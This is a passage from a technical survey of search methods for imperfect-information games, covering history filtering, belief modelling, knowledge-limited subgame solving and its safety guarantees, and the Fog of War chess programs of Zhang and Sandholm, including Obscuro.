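2. In that game, White sees the pawn on g5 but not the one on d5. Black's second move might have been different: 1. b3 g5 2. Nh3 a6.
3. Black's bishop no longer has a view of h3, so there might be a pawn there instead of a knight: 1. b3 g5 2. h3 a6.
4. White now sees no black piece at all, so Black might have moved a different pawn first: 1. b3 h5 2. h3 a6.
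5. Black still cannot see h3, so the knight might be there after all: 1. b3 h5 2. Nh3 a6.
6. White's knight blocks her own pawn and does not attack h4. Black might have advanced the same pawn twice: 1. b3 h5 2. Nh3 h4.
7. Black knows that something on h3 is blocking her pawn, but not what. It might be a pawn: 1. b3 h5 2. h3 h4.
8. White knows that something on h4 is blocking *her* pawn. It might be the queen: 1. b3 e5 2. h3 Qh4.
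9. Black's queen sees neither b3 nor f3, so White might have started with a knight move: 1. Nf3 e5 2. h3 Qh4.

Zhang and Sandholm's computer search found that two positions after two moves each can be ten steps apart, but never more.

It isn't clear that a program can efficiently decide whether two histories belong to the same common-knowledge set. In the worst case, it may have to generate the whole set.

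### When finding one history is hard

Search methods that reason about a public state first need some of the histories that belong to it. Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023) study this task, which they call *history filtering*, in *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*. Given the rules, the public observations so far and the players' strategies, the program has to find histories that fit the observations and have a positive reach probability. It may need just one, a random sample that follows the reach probabilities, or a complete list. An algorithm counts as efficient if its number of steps grows at most polynomially with the length of the observation sequence.

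A program can easily check a proposed history by replaying it and comparing the observations. Finding one that fits can be much harder. Consider a game in which the first player secretly assigns true or false to each of m variables. The players have no real choices after that, but after every move the game publicly announces a random statement about three of the variables that is true under the secret assignment, such as "a or b or not c". Each history corresponds to one assignment, so finding a history that fits the public state requires finding an assignment that makes every announced statement true.

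This is the problem 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment satisfies a list of such statements. Any list that can be satisfied could come up in this game, so a fast general method for finding a single consistent history would solve every satisfiable instance of 3-SAT. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which is still an open question, though most computer scientists expect it to be false. Sampling or listing histories is at least as hard as finding one.

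Solinas and colleagues prove that finding a history in one player's infoset is, in general, as hard as finding one in a public state, because each problem can be turned into the other. For example, making one player's private observations public turns her infoset into a public state. Determinization needs only worlds that fit one player's observations, but even finding one such world can therefore be intractable. These are worst-case results about games in general, and the rules of a particular game may make the task easy.

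Listing every history in a public state is efficient if and only if the number of histories after t observations is bounded by a polynomial in t, a condition the paper calls *sparsity*. A program can then build the list one observation at a time, extending each history that fits so far by every possible action and outcome and discarding the extensions that don't match the next observation. Sparsity keeps the list short at every stage. Without it, no method can be efficient, because writing out the list takes too long.

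Hold'em is sparse because each player has two cards, so the number of deals grows only polynomially with the size of the deck. If the number of cards per player grows too, the number of deals grows exponentially and the game is *dense*. Sparsity describes growth, so a sparse game can still be large. The public states of skat and hearts are also bounded in size, but they contain too many histories for a program to list in practice.

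Fog of War chess behaves like a dense game. An outside observer sees almost nothing, so the number of histories she has to consider multiplies with nearly every move. A player's list is more manageable, averaging 17,264 positions, because it merges histories that lead to the same position and each new observation rules out many of them.

### Moving from one deal to another

When the list is too long, a program can sample from it instead. Solinas and colleagues developed a method for trick-taking games such as bridge, skat and hearts. In these games, a sampled deal must be consistent with the play so far, and a random deal often would not be. A card already played must have been in that player's hand, and a player who fails to follow suit has no cards left in that suit.

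Suppose two players each have three hidden cards, and the unseen cards are three spades, one heart and two diamonds. The first player has shown that she has no diamonds, and the second has shown that she has no hearts. The first must then have the heart and two spades, and the second must have both diamonds and the other spade. Only three deals are possible, one for each spade the second player might have.

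With more players, the program finds a first legal deal by treating the problem as a flow through a network. Cards flow from suits to players, and there is no connection where a player has shown that she is out of a suit. Standard algorithms solve such flow problems quickly. The program then moves from deal to deal:

1. It lists the neighbours of the current deal. To make a neighbour, it gives one player an extra card of one suit in exchange for a card of another, and then makes similar exchanges for other players until every suit has the right number of cards again.
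2. It picks a neighbour at random.
3. It moves there with probability min(1, P(h′)n(h) / (P(h)n(h′))), and otherwise stays where it is. Here h and h′ are the histories with the current and the proposed deal, P is the reach probability and n is the number of neighbours.

The program uses only the ratio of the two reach probabilities, so it never has to sum reach probabilities over the whole public state or know how many histories there are. The neighbour counts keep it from visiting deals too often just because they can be reached from many others. Solinas and colleagues prove that, over a long run, the program visits each history in proportion to its reach probability.

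They tested it on Oh Hell, a trick-taking game, by estimating the average result from public states under fixed strategies learned by reinforcement learning. The largest public states had 544,320 histories. With 20 steps before each sample, 400 samples, or 8,000 steps in total, were enough for a good estimate. Listing every history would have meant constructing all 544,320 and computing their reach probabilities. The estimates were almost as good as those from samples of the exact distribution, and better than those from uniformly drawn histories with corrective weights.

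The method needs the players' strategies, which must give every legal action a positive probability. Equilibrium strategies often don't. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player never bets a queen in equilibrium. The method also needs a way to construct a first history and its neighbours, which someone has to design for each kind of game.

Its main source of bias is the starting point, because after a limited number of steps the samples still lean towards the deal that the program began with. Nobody has proved how many steps are enough. The experiments suggest that a small number is enough for public states with half a million histories, but a public state in Oh Hell with a full deck can have more than 10⁶¹. The experiments measured only the accuracy of value estimates, and Solinas and colleagues caution that more accurate estimates don't guarantee better search.

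### Retraining a belief model at every move

A neural network can learn to produce hidden states directly from what a player or an observer has seen, as the belief network does in Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program, Ataraxos. Such a *belief model* learns from games played with particular strategies, but search changes the strategies during play, and the correct beliefs change with them. In principle the network could take the strategies as an input, but a strategy in a large game is itself a large network, and by 2022 nobody had made this work.

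Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, avoid the problem by training the belief model a little more at each move, after the players' current strategies are fixed. The program:

1. samples hidden states from its current belief model
2. simulates one move from each of them, using the strategies that the players are actually following
3. records which public observation each simulated move would produce
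4. trains the model further on these pairs of observations and hidden states.

The model can be used as soon as the real observation arrives. The network doesn't need the players' strategies as an input because they already affect the training data. The method requires a simulator, a belief model trained in advance, the players' strategies and a lot of computation. In the experiments, the program made 10,000 training updates at every decision.

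The samples are biased because each belief model learns from the one before it. If a model wrongly treats a hidden state as impossible, that state's successors will never appear in the next round of training data. An unbiased alternative is to play complete games from the start with the same strategies and keep only those that match every observation so far, but after many moves almost none would match. The short simulation introduces some error but provides data about the situation that has actually come up.

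Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning in two-player Hanabi using the cross-entropy per card, which is lower when the model gives the true cards a higher probability. When search chose both players' moves, fine-tuning reduced the cross-entropy from 1.81 to 1.62, while an estimate based only on the rules scored 2.12. Fine-tuning also reduced it from 1.67 to 1.58 when both players kept to the fixed strategies that the model had trained on. The researchers had expected this second gain because a network of limited size cannot learn the right belief for every possible game, and fine-tuning concentrates the network on the next few possibilities.

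They then ran search with the sampled beliefs. In versions of Hanabi where a program could still compute exact beliefs, search did about equally well with either kind. In larger versions, where exact beliefs could not be computed, search with sampled beliefs played substantially better than no search. This is good evidence that sampled beliefs work in cooperative play, but Hanabi players share a goal, so nobody was trying to exploit errors in the model.

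### Compressing a belief into a vector

A *particle filter* is an older way to track a changing belief without any training. It keeps a set of weighted guesses, called particles. After every observation, it simulates each particle one step forward and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of that observation. It then duplicates particles with high weights and drops those with low ones.

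Duplicating particles never adds a missing state, so after many observations only a few distinct states may be left, a failure called *impoverishment*. If the true state isn't among them, the filter cannot recover it. The number of particles needed to prevent this can grow exponentially with the number of hidden variables.

*Neural Bayesian Filtering* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stored particles with a fixed-length vector. An encoder network turns a weighted set of states into the vector, and a generator network produces new states from it. At each observation, the program generates a fresh set of particles, simulates and weights them as an ordinary particle filter would, and encodes the result as the next vector. It doesn't copy old particles, so the losses from duplication don't build up.

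The rules and strategies affect the program only through the simulation, so it can switch to new strategies without retraining, provided the resulting beliefs resemble those it trained on. It still needs access to the strategies and a way to compute how likely each observation is.

The paper proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of particles n grows, assuming the networks represent every belief exactly. The original proof also assumes that every observation has some minimum positive probability from every state. Many games with hidden information violate this second assumption. In Fog of War chess, for example, seeing an empty square rules out every position with a piece there.

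The first experiments covered a small grid world, the card game Goofspiel and an object-locating task. Later experiments compared the method with particle filters in a pursuit game, in which a sensor reports the distances to moving targets but not which distance belongs to which target. With one target, a particle filter with 32,768 particles had a lower error score (1.09) than the new method with 512 particles (1.29). With five targets, the new method had the lower error score, 0.94 against 1.69.

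The bias in this method comes from the networks. Solinas and colleagues tested the single-target version on targets that followed four strategies absent from training, and it did worse than the particle filter on all four. The gap was largest when the target stayed close to the walls, because the training strategies had rarely produced beliefs of that shape. Using more particles doesn't solve this, because the vector has a fixed length and the encoder doesn't necessarily get more accurate as the set grows. The same could happen in a game if search leads the players into situations the training games seldom reached.

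*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to single-agent planning and describes another way a compressed belief can go wrong. Suppose each of two cells may contain an object. In one belief, exactly one cell is occupied, and in the other, either both are or neither is. Each cell is occupied half the time in both beliefs, so a summary that records only the average for each cell is the same for both. For at least one of the beliefs, a generator working from that summary must therefore put at least half of its probability on states that the belief rules out. To avoid this, the paper's encoder also records how often pairs of variables take particular values together.

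Even so, a single update can go badly wrong. If an observation is very informative and the current belief is far from anything in training, the generated particles may miss most or all of the states that remain possible. The next vector then describes the wrong belief, and later updates may never recover the missing states. Solinas and colleagues report that in practice this happens only in extreme cases.

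## Solving only the states within a few steps of knowledge

A Fog of War chess program can usually list its own infoset, but not the whole common-knowledge set that a gadget game requires. *Knowledge-limited subgame solving* (KLSS), which Zhang and Sandholm introduced in 2021, includes only the histories within a chosen number of steps of the player's infoset and holds her strategy fixed beyond them. Solving one such subgame never makes the blueprint more exploitable, but solving a separate one at every infoset sometimes does, and most of the theory of KLSS is about preventing that.

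### Which histories the solver keeps

Suppose the player is at infoset I. For a chosen odd number k, k-KLSS treats the histories where the subgame could begin according to their distance from I:

- It keeps the histories in the order-k set, along with everything that can follow them. The solver chooses new strategies for both players there.
- It freezes the histories that are in the order-(k+1) set but not in the order-k set. There the player follows the blueprint and only the opponent can change what she does.
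- It deletes the rest.

The order k has to be odd because a player can't use a new strategy in only part of an infoset. For odd k, the order-k set consists of whole infosets of the player, and the order-(k+1) set consists of whole infosets of the opponent.

The program also removes the frozen histories from the solver's game. The player's action probabilities in those histories are known, so the payoff depends only on the opponent's choices. Before removing the histories, the program computes once how much each of those choices gives the opponent and adds that amount to her payoffs.

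The solver loses nothing by deleting the rest, provided the player's strategy outside the order-k set stays fixed. The opponent's infosets outside the set contain no history at which the player's strategy changes, so her best response and payoff there are the same whichever strategy the solver picks. This remains true later in the game because players have perfect recall, so an opponent who can tell two histories apart now can always tell their continuations apart. The solver can also always return the blueprint, which has a margin of zero everywhere, so the safety proof for Resolve carries over to a single KLSS solution.

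For example, in the number game from the introduction, chance draws n from 1 to N and the infosets form a chain. The first player wins n if both choose heads, N − n if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. The second player loses whatever the first wins.

Let N be 10, let the blueprint play heads half the time everywhere, and let the first player be at {2,3}. With k = 1, the solver keeps n = 2 and n = 3, freezes n = 1 and n = 4, and deletes 5 to 10. If q is the new probability of heads at {2,3}, the first player's expected winnings are:

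| Second player's infoset | Her choice | Frozen history | Kept history |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | Heads | 0.5 (n = 1) | 2q (n = 2) |
| {1,2} | Tails | 4.5 (n = 1) | 8(1 − q) (n = 2) |
| {3,4} | Heads | 2 (n = 4) | 3q (n = 3) |
| {3,4} | Tails | 3 (n = 4) | 7(1 − q) (n = 3) |

The two numbers in each of the second player's infosets are equally likely, so her expected loss is half the sum of the two entries. Against the blueprint she chooses heads at both and loses 0.75 at {1,2} and 1.75 at {3,4}. Maxmargin raises q to 5/6, which adds 1/3 to her loss at each infoset, for losses of 1.08 and 2.08.

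If N were a million, the calculation would be the same size, but the common-knowledge set would contain all million numbers. The reduction is larger in Fog of War chess. Zhang and Sandholm note that an infoset can contain 10⁷ positions, so even the order-2 set can reach 10¹⁴, and they focus on k = 1. They don't expect KLSS to improve on existing methods in two-player hold'em, where the common-knowledge set is small.

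### Every infoset correcting the same mistake

The solution for {2,3} is an improvement only if the first player keeps to the blueprint at her other infosets, but the program will search at those too. Suppose n is 1, which the first player knows. If the probability of heads at {2,3} is still 1/2, the solver's solution is to always play heads, because this raises the second player's loss at {1,2} from 0.75 to 1. When the two solutions are combined, the first player always plays heads when n is 1 and plays heads with probability 5/6 when n is 2. The second player, who can't tell those numbers apart, switches to tails and loses only 0.67. This is less than the 0.75 lost under the blueprint, even though each solution alone improves on the blueprint at {1,2}.

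How bad this can get depends on how many of the player's infosets overlap with the same infoset of the opponent. In Zhang and Sandholm's counterexample, they all do. Chance draws n from 1 to 100, and only the player sees it. Then she and the opponent each choose heads or tails. The opponent wins a chip if the choices match and loses one if they differ.

The player's equilibrium strategies are those that play heads half the time on average over all n. The blueprint plays heads with probability 0.52 whatever the number, so an opponent who always chooses heads wins 0.04 chips a game. Suppose the player learns that n is 17 and runs 1-KLSS. The solver holds the other 99 infosets at 0.52 and looks for the best strategy at this one. Heads is slightly too common overall, so it plays tails every time, and the average probability of heads becomes

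(99 · 0.52 + 0) / 100 = 0.5148.

That is an improvement, and the solver would move the average further if it could do so from one infoset. But the same reasoning applies for 18, 19 and every other number, so a program that searches whenever it has to move always plays tails. An opponent who always chooses tails then wins a chip every game, and exploitability rises from 0.04 to 1. With N numbers and a blueprint of 1/2 + 2/N, exploitability rises by a factor of N/4.

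The blueprint in this example is nearly perfect, but it makes the same small mistake everywhere. A comparable poker blueprint would fold slightly too often with every hand. A search that tried to correct the excess folding across all hands with each hand it held would fold far too rarely.

### Ways to make it safe

One fix is to write each solution permanently into the blueprint before solving anything else. Zhang and Sandholm prove that, for any k, exploitability then never rises from one blueprint to the next. With 100 numbers, the first three infosets to come up would switch to pure tails, lowering the average probability of heads to 0.5044. The fourth would lower its probability of heads from 0.52 to 0.08, which makes the average exactly 1/2, and no later search could improve on that blueprint.

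The program has to play the old blueprint in the current game and can use the new solution only in later games. Otherwise the infoset it changes depends on what has just happened in this game. A program that starts from 0.52, learns n and plays its new solution will play tails for every n, and storing the solution afterwards doesn't help in the game already lost. This repair is therefore more a way to train between games than to search during one. It also requires the program to store every subgame it has solved, which is practical only if the same few lines of play keep coming up. An opponent can influence which blueprint the program ends up with, but this doesn't help her if the original blueprint was close to equilibrium, since all the later ones are at least as close.

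The second repair limits where the program searches. Connect two of the player's infosets whenever some infoset of the opponent overlaps with both. Zhang and Sandholm prove that if the blueprint is within ε of equilibrium, running 1-KLSS at a set of infosets keeps it within ε, on two conditions:

- no two infosets in the set are connected
- whenever the set contains an infoset, it also contains the player's earlier infosets on the way there.

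Under the first condition, each of the opponent's infosets feels the effect of only one solution, so nothing can add up.

To avoid ruling out the same infosets in every game, the program can decide at random whether to search at an infoset or play the blueprint to the end of the game. This is safe if the probability of searching is at most 1/n, where n is the number of colours needed to colour the infosets so that connected ones differ. The number game needs two colours because its infosets form a chain, so the program can search half the time. The game with 100 numbers needs 100 because each infoset is connected to all the others, so the program can search one time in a hundred. A perfect-information game has only one infoset to colour, so the program can always search. The number of colours needed for a position in Fog of War chess is unclear, but with thousands of overlapping infosets,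 a program following this rule would seldom search.

The last option is to search everywhere and accept a weaker guarantee. Zhang and Sandholm prove that if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, running 1-KLSS at every infoset gives an *affine equilibrium*. This is a weighted sum of equilibrium strategies whose weights add up to 1 but can be negative or larger than 1. The sum is itself an equilibrium strategy if no weight is negative, but otherwise it may not be.

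The difference is large in a game where the player learns a number from 1 to 5 and hides a coin showing heads or tails. The opponent doesn't know the number. She can pass for a payoff of 0, or guess, in which case she wins 2 if she is right and loses 3 if she is wrong. Guessing heads has a positive expected payoff only if the coin shows heads more than 60% of the time, and guessing tails only if it shows heads less than 40% of the time. Any strategy that shows heads between 40% and 60% of the time, averaged over the five numbers, is therefore an equilibrium strategy for the player.

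Suppose the blueprint hides heads with probability 1/2 for every number. If the player always hides heads with the number 1 and keeps the blueprint for the other four, the average probability of heads is exactly 60%. That is as good as any other solution, so the solver may return it. If the solver makes the same change for each of the five numbers, the player always hides heads, and an opponent who guesses heads wins 2 every time. The combined strategy is the sum of the five single changes minus four times the blueprint, so the weights are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4.

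The player is still protected against opponents who play an equilibrium strategy. Every equilibrium strategy earns the value of the game against such an opponent, and payoffs are linear in the player's strategy, so a weighted sum of equilibrium strategies with weights adding up to 1 earns the value too. In the example, the opponent's only equilibrium strategy is to pass, and always hiding heads loses nothing against that. To exploit the player, the opponent has to start guessing, and then she loses 3 each time if the player switches to tails. This protection is weaker against an opponent who has studied a program's games and knows it won't switch, because she can guess heads without that risk.

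The guarantee also requires the blueprint to be an exact equilibrium. With an approximate one, the error can grow in proportion to the size of the game, as in the hundred-numbers example. The proofs of the second and third results work only for k = 1. For larger k, the solver also computes strategies for infosets the player now knows she isn't in, and she may never play those strategies. Zhang and Sandholm left open what happens for k between 1 and infinity, and no proof covered that range in 2021, even though a larger k takes in more of the opponent's reasoning.

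### Exploitability in small games

The experiments used none of these repairs and applied plain 1-KLSS at every infoset. Zhang and Sandholm deliberately made the blueprints weak. Each blueprint was the least exploitable strategy that played every action with probability at least 0.25/m at an infoset with m actions. Such a blueprint plays bad actions a little too often everywhere, which is the kind of mistake the theory warns about. For some versions of poker, they instead forced the blueprint to bet, or to fold, at least a quarter of the time.

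The table shows exploitability with all payoffs scaled between −1 and 1. The last column gives the order at which the knowledge sets stop growing. The prizes in Goofspiel came in either random or increasing order.

| Game | Blueprint | After 1-KLSS | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex, 2×2 | 0.0683 | 0.0625 | 13 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, random | 0.171 | 0.077 | 4 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, increasing | 0.17 | 0 | 4 |
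| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 | 3 |
| Kuhn poker, forced betting | 0.0035 | 0 | 3 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 | 3 |
| Leduc hold'em, forced folding | 0.0065 | 0.0057 | 3 |
| Leduc hold'em, forced betting | 0.0097 | 0.0096 | 3 |
| Liar's Dice, 5-sided die | 0.181 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Number game, N = 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0098 | 99 |

Search lowered exploitability in every game except the number game, where it made the blueprint about seven and a half times as exploitable. Exploitability fell to zero in two rows of the table, while the Leduc blueprints improved by between 1% and 12%. In a second set of tests, the blueprint was an exact equilibrium strategy, so search could only match it or make it worse. Search never made it worse, even though Zhang and Sandholm reset the solver before every subgame so that it couldn't simply return its previous answer. The trick with the five numbers and the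 hidden coin is therefore possible in theory but didn't occur in these games.

This is decent evidence that overcorrection is rarer than the counterexample suggests, but its implications for a game the size of chess are less clear. The largest game in the table has about 51,000 histories. In Liar's Dice with one five-sided die each, an infoset of the opponent overlaps with five of the player's, so at most five solutions can push in the same direction. In Fog of War chess the number could be in the millions. Exploitability can't be computed for that game, and Zhang and Sandholm remark in their 2026 paper that it is hard even to define safety for their program, since neither the strategy it starts from nor the one it computes covers the whole game.

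### Requiring an improvement against every opponent

*Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presents Safe-1-KLSS, a version that is always safe. Ordinary safe solving checks the opponent's best reply at each of her infosets. According to Zhang and Sandholm, Safe-1-KLSS instead requires the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against *every* opponent strategy, counting only the histories in the player's own infoset.

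This is enough because the player's total payoff against a given opponent strategy is the sum of what she earns from each of her infosets. If no infoset contributes less than it did under the blueprint, the total can't be lower either, and this holds for every opponent strategy, including the best response. Combining the separate solutions therefore can't lower her total below the blueprint's, however many infosets the program searches.

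But this requirement can block useful changes. With the hundred numbers, playing heads less often at n = 17 helps the player against an opponent who chooses heads and hurts her against one who chooses tails. Playing heads more often does the reverse. So Safe-1-KLSS has to leave the probability at 0.52, as it does at every other number. The player can't reach the equilibrium, although never playing heads at a few numbers would bring her close to it. In the ten-number game, it also leaves {2,3} at 1/2, whereas ordinary 1-KLSS moved it to 5/6. Safe-1-KLSS can still remove mistakes that hurt the player whatever the opponent does, such as forfeiting in Coin Toss when guessing would be better.

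Zhang and Sandholm made essentially this objection in 2026, arguing that the condition keeps the strategy close to the blueprint and so removes much of the benefit of searching, especially when the blueprint is bad. In their chess programs, the blueprint is whatever the previous, shallower search produced, which they expect to be poor several moves ahead. They add that Safe-1-KLSS drops everything outside the player's infoset, so the program couldn't find bluffs that take many moves to work. They argue for an unsafe method because it should help most when the blueprint is weak. This fits the counterexample, where the blueprint was almost perfect and search could do much more harm than good, but they offer it as a heuristic, not a theorem.

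The objection has less force in games where a good blueprint exists. Liu and colleagues found that in medium-sized poker games Safe-1-KLSS was orders of magnitude faster than subgame solving with the whole common-knowledge set. They also introduced *opponent-limited subgame solving*, which limits the ways the opponent can reach the subgame and act within it. The poker program Modicum restricts the opponent similarly with its continuation strategies. Giving the opponent fewer options makes solving faster, but a real opponent can choose options that were left out, so the method keeps only part of the safety guarantee, and only in the limit. Opponent-limited solving was also orders of magnitude faster than common-knowledge solving in poker, and it significantly improved play in a two-player version of Mahjong that is too big for the older methods.

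### When even one infoset is too large

1-KLSS still needs the player's whole infoset, which is easy to list in hold'em but impossible to list in GuanDan, a four-player card game in which each player starts with 27 cards. In *Efficient Subgame Refinement for Extensive-form Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues estimate that a GuanDan infoset can contain up to 10³⁰ histories. Their method, *generative subgame solving*, samples histories from the infoset and solves the subgame that begins from them. For each history it samples, it also includes the others in the infoset that the opponent can't distinguish from it.

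Ignoring histories has a price, and they prove an upper limit on it. Let ω(h) be the probability that the sample includes history h. Let π(h) be the contribution of chance and the player to reaching the opponent's infoset that contains h. Finally, let δ(h) be how much more the opponent could earn there if the player swapped the blueprint for the worst possible strategy. Then searching at infoset I raises exploitability by at most

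the maximum over h in I of (1 − ω(h)) · π(h) · δ(h).

The extra term is zero if the sample always includes everything, but a small sample leaves most of δ in place. However, δ is smaller when the blueprint is bad, since there is less to lose, so Ge and colleagues recommend the method for games with a coarse blueprint and suggest switching to a safer method as play shrinks the subgame. The bound applies to a search at one infoset with the blueprint played everywhere else. It doesn't cover the combined effect of solutions at many infosets, which caused the failure in the example with the hundred numbers.

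The method chooses subsets whose members differ from one another, to make a small sample more useful. In research games, it did about as well as KLSS in much less computing time, and it did better than KLSS in the relatively large ones under a time limit. It also improved significantly on the blueprint in GuanDan.

### The 2021 dark chess agent

Zhang and Sandholm's own large-scale test of KLSS used Fog of War (dark) chess. No blueprint existed, and computing one was infeasible. Their program has only an evaluation function, taken from Stockfish 13, the strongest chess engine at the time. It runs Stockfish at depth 1 on a position and converts the result, x pawns, to tanh(x/6). A lead of one pawn becomes 0.17, six pawns 0.76 and twelve pawns 0.96, so extra material makes little difference once the lead is large.

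A single value per position is unsound at the edge of a search tree, as the modified rock-paper-scissors showed. Zhang and Sandholm's defence is that in this game the value of a position depends mostly on the material left, which both players know, and that searching deeper has much the same effect as giving the opponent more continuation strategies. On each turn the program does roughly the following:

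1. It updates its list of every position that fits its observations, which rarely exceeds 10⁷.
2. It takes the positions from this list that its previous search had already reached. If there are fewer than 200, it adds random ones from the list.
3. It builds a 1-KLSS gadget game from these positions, using the strategies from the previous search as the blueprint, and finds an exact equilibrium by linear programming.
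4. It adds new positions to the tree wherever a player's equilibrium strategy leads to the edge, solves the larger game, and continues until time runs out.
5. It draws a move at random from the final strategy.

In step 4, if both players' strategies lead to a position, the program adds every legal move there. If only one player's strategy does, it adds only the most promising move. It always tries captures, checks and promotions first, because a shallow evaluation is most likely to be wrong about those moves.

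The program has no search results for the random positions in step 2, so it assumes that the opponent knows exactly where all the pieces are in those positions. Their alternate value is the lower of Stockfish's evaluation and the program's estimate of its own prospects from the previous turn. Without this cap, a position that might be easy to win for a player who knew she was in it would set a target that the program can't reach without that knowledge.

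The program also merges histories that lead to the same position, keeping one of them at random. In poker this could make the program too optimistic, because the opponent may know different things after different histories. Zhang and Sandholm expect little harm in chess, where information goes out of date quickly. The program penalizes moves that would leave the list of positions long, but the penalty hardly matters until the list is dangerously long. With 10,000 positions, it is at most 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1.

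For the gadget game, the program uses reach Maxmargin as long as it can make all the margins positive, and otherwise switches to Resolve. Maxmargin assumes that the opponent will be wherever she does best, so the program uses a pessimistic assumption when it is doing well. When every margin is negative, Resolve amounts to assuming that all the starting positions are equally likely, which is a more optimistic assumption for when the program is in trouble. In the paper's experiments, this combination played best.

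The guarantee that 1-KLSS produces an affine equilibrium doesn't apply here, because it assumes a blueprint in exact equilibrium. What supports the program is how well it played, on one machine with six processor cores:

| Opponent | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline program | 100 | Won 59.5 to 40.5 |
| One of the authors, rated about 1700 | Over 20 | Lost two, won the rest |
| Luis Chan, rated 2416 | 10 | Lost 9 to 1 |

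The baseline was mostly the same program, but it accounted for hidden information only on the first move of its search and then used Stockfish's ordinary perfect-information search. The margin is statistically significant at the 95% level, but not huge. Chan was ranked first on chess.com for fast games of this variant. Zhang and Sandholm estimated the program's rating at about 2000, a strong level, but the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten games against one expert and about two dozen against an author.

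The program bluffed by attacking with undefended pieces and made moves that worked only because the opponent couldn't see them, neither of which the baseline could do. Against Chan, the program often gained a large advantage in the opening and middlegame, then lost it in the endgame by playing too pessimistically.

Some weaknesses come from how the search carries over from move to move. A history is dropped once play passes the edge of the tree that contained it. This assumes, in effect, that the opponent knew the exact position d moves ago, where d is the depth of the search. Frozen histories are also lost after a few moves, because the program never extends the tree below them. Zhang and Sandholm note in their 2026 paper that the 2021 program could therefore find only bluffs that brought a benefit soon. Its successor, Obscuro, unfreezes these histories.

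## Obscuro: search in Fog of War chess

Obscuro, which Zhang and Sandholm present in their 2026 paper, beat the top-ranked human player of Fog of War chess by 16 games to 4. Their 2021 program had lost 9 to 1 to the player who was ranked first at the time. Obscuro has no blueprint for the whole game and never trained on it. All its play comes from search during the game, with the ordinary chess engine Stockfish to evaluate positions. On each turn, Obscuro does the following:

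1. It updates its list of all the positions that fit its observations.
2. It builds a subgame from the part of last turn's search tree that still matters, plus some positions from the list.
3. It solves the subgame with a form of CFR while adding new positions to the tree.
4. When its time for the move runs out, it picks a move from the last strategy it computed.

### Building the subgame

The list usually holds at most a million positions, which fit in memory but are far too many to search. Like the 2021 program, Obscuro starts with the listed positions that its previous search reached and adds random ones from the list if there are too few, but its target is 256 positions.

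The subgame also needs positions that the program can rule out but the opponent can't. *Knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving* (KLUSS) keeps every position in the old tree that the opponent can't tell apart from one in the program's own infoset, and deletes everything further away. The 2021 program used the same positions but froze its own strategy at the ones it could rule out, while Obscuro computes a new strategy there too.

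The gadget game then needs an alternate value for each of the opponent's infosets. For the randomly added positions, Obscuro keeps the 2021 rule, which assumes that the opponent knows the exact position. For the others, it uses the value the opponent gets when both sides follow the old strategies, and it estimates gifts the same way. The textbook choice is the value the opponent could get with a best response to the old strategy. Deep in the tree, though, the old strategy comes from very little computation, and a best response would exploit every mistake in it. The two values would be equal if the old strategies were in equilibrium.

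### What unfreezing changes

Freezing helped the 2021 program because it solved subgames by linear programming, and freezing positions makes the linear program smaller. CFR has to keep the frozen positions in the tree, so freezing doesn't make its problem smaller. CFR can also skip branches that the opponent never plays into, so its running time grows more slowly than the tree.

The main benefit is that Obscuro can bluff for longer. If a player attacks with an undefended bishop, the bluff works when the opponent has to allow for a position where the bishop is defended, and its value depends on what the player would do in that other position. The 2021 program dropped such positions from its search after a few moves, but Obscuro can continue searching from them as it does from any others.

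The drawback is a weaker guarantee, as in the number game. Suppose N is 10, the blueprint plays heads half the time, and the first player is at {4,5}. The second player is then at {3,4}, where she loses 1.75 on average against the blueprint, or at {5,6}, where she loses 2.25. With 1-KLSS, Maxmargin leaves the blueprint's strategy unchanged, because playing heads less often would help her at {3,4} and playing it more often would help her at {5,6}.

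KLUSS also chooses new strategies for n = 3 and n = 6. Its solution plays heads 28% of the time at {4,5}, always at 3 and 62% of the time at 6. Together, these would raise the second player's loss by 0.31 at both of her infosets. But the first player is at {4,5} and plays only that part of the solution. If the first player would still have followed the blueprint at 3 and 6, the second player's loss falls to 1.31 at {3,4} and 2.2 at {5,6}. So even one KLUSS solution can make a strategy more exploitable, which a single KLSS solution never does.

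In this game, the solutions combine better if the first player runs KLUSS at every infoset. The second player then loses about 1.48 on average, compared with 1.25 against the blueprint. No theorem guarantees this in general.

Zhang and Sandholm call their method 2-KLUSS because the amount of computation it needs depends on the order-2 set, and they describe it as treating this set as if it were the whole common-knowledge set. Kubicek and colleagues use 1-KLUSS for a smaller subgame that starts only from the histories in the player's own infoset. Neither method freezes the strategies.

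### Running two gadget games at once

Like the 2021 program, Obscuro uses Maxmargin if it can hold the opponent to her alternate values everywhere, and Resolve otherwise. It builds both gadget games on top of the same tree, so every CFR pass below the starting positions is useful for both, and Obscuro can switch between them several times during one search.

The switch is gradual. Let r(J) be the probability that the opponent enters the subgame at infoset J in Resolve, s(J) the probability that she picks J in Maxmargin, and p the largest r(J). CFR gives each infoset the weight

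p · α(J) · r(J) + (1 − p) · s(J).

If the opponent always prefers to stop in Resolve, p is 0 and only Maxmargin counts. If she enters some infoset with certainty, p is 1 and only Resolve counts.

The factor α(J) is the probability that Resolve's chance move picks J. In a game without chance moves, the usual method gives all the opponent's infosets the same probability. Obscuro mixes this with the strategy y that its last search computed for the opponent:

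α(J) = ½ · ( y(J) / Σ y(J′) + 1/n ),

where n is the number of opponent infosets at the start of the subgame and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose there are four and the last search gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their weights are then 0.575, 0.175, 0.125 and 0.125. Positions that the opponent probably steered towards count most, but the others still count, which matters because Resolve is only correct if every infoset has a positive probability.

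### Predictive CFR+

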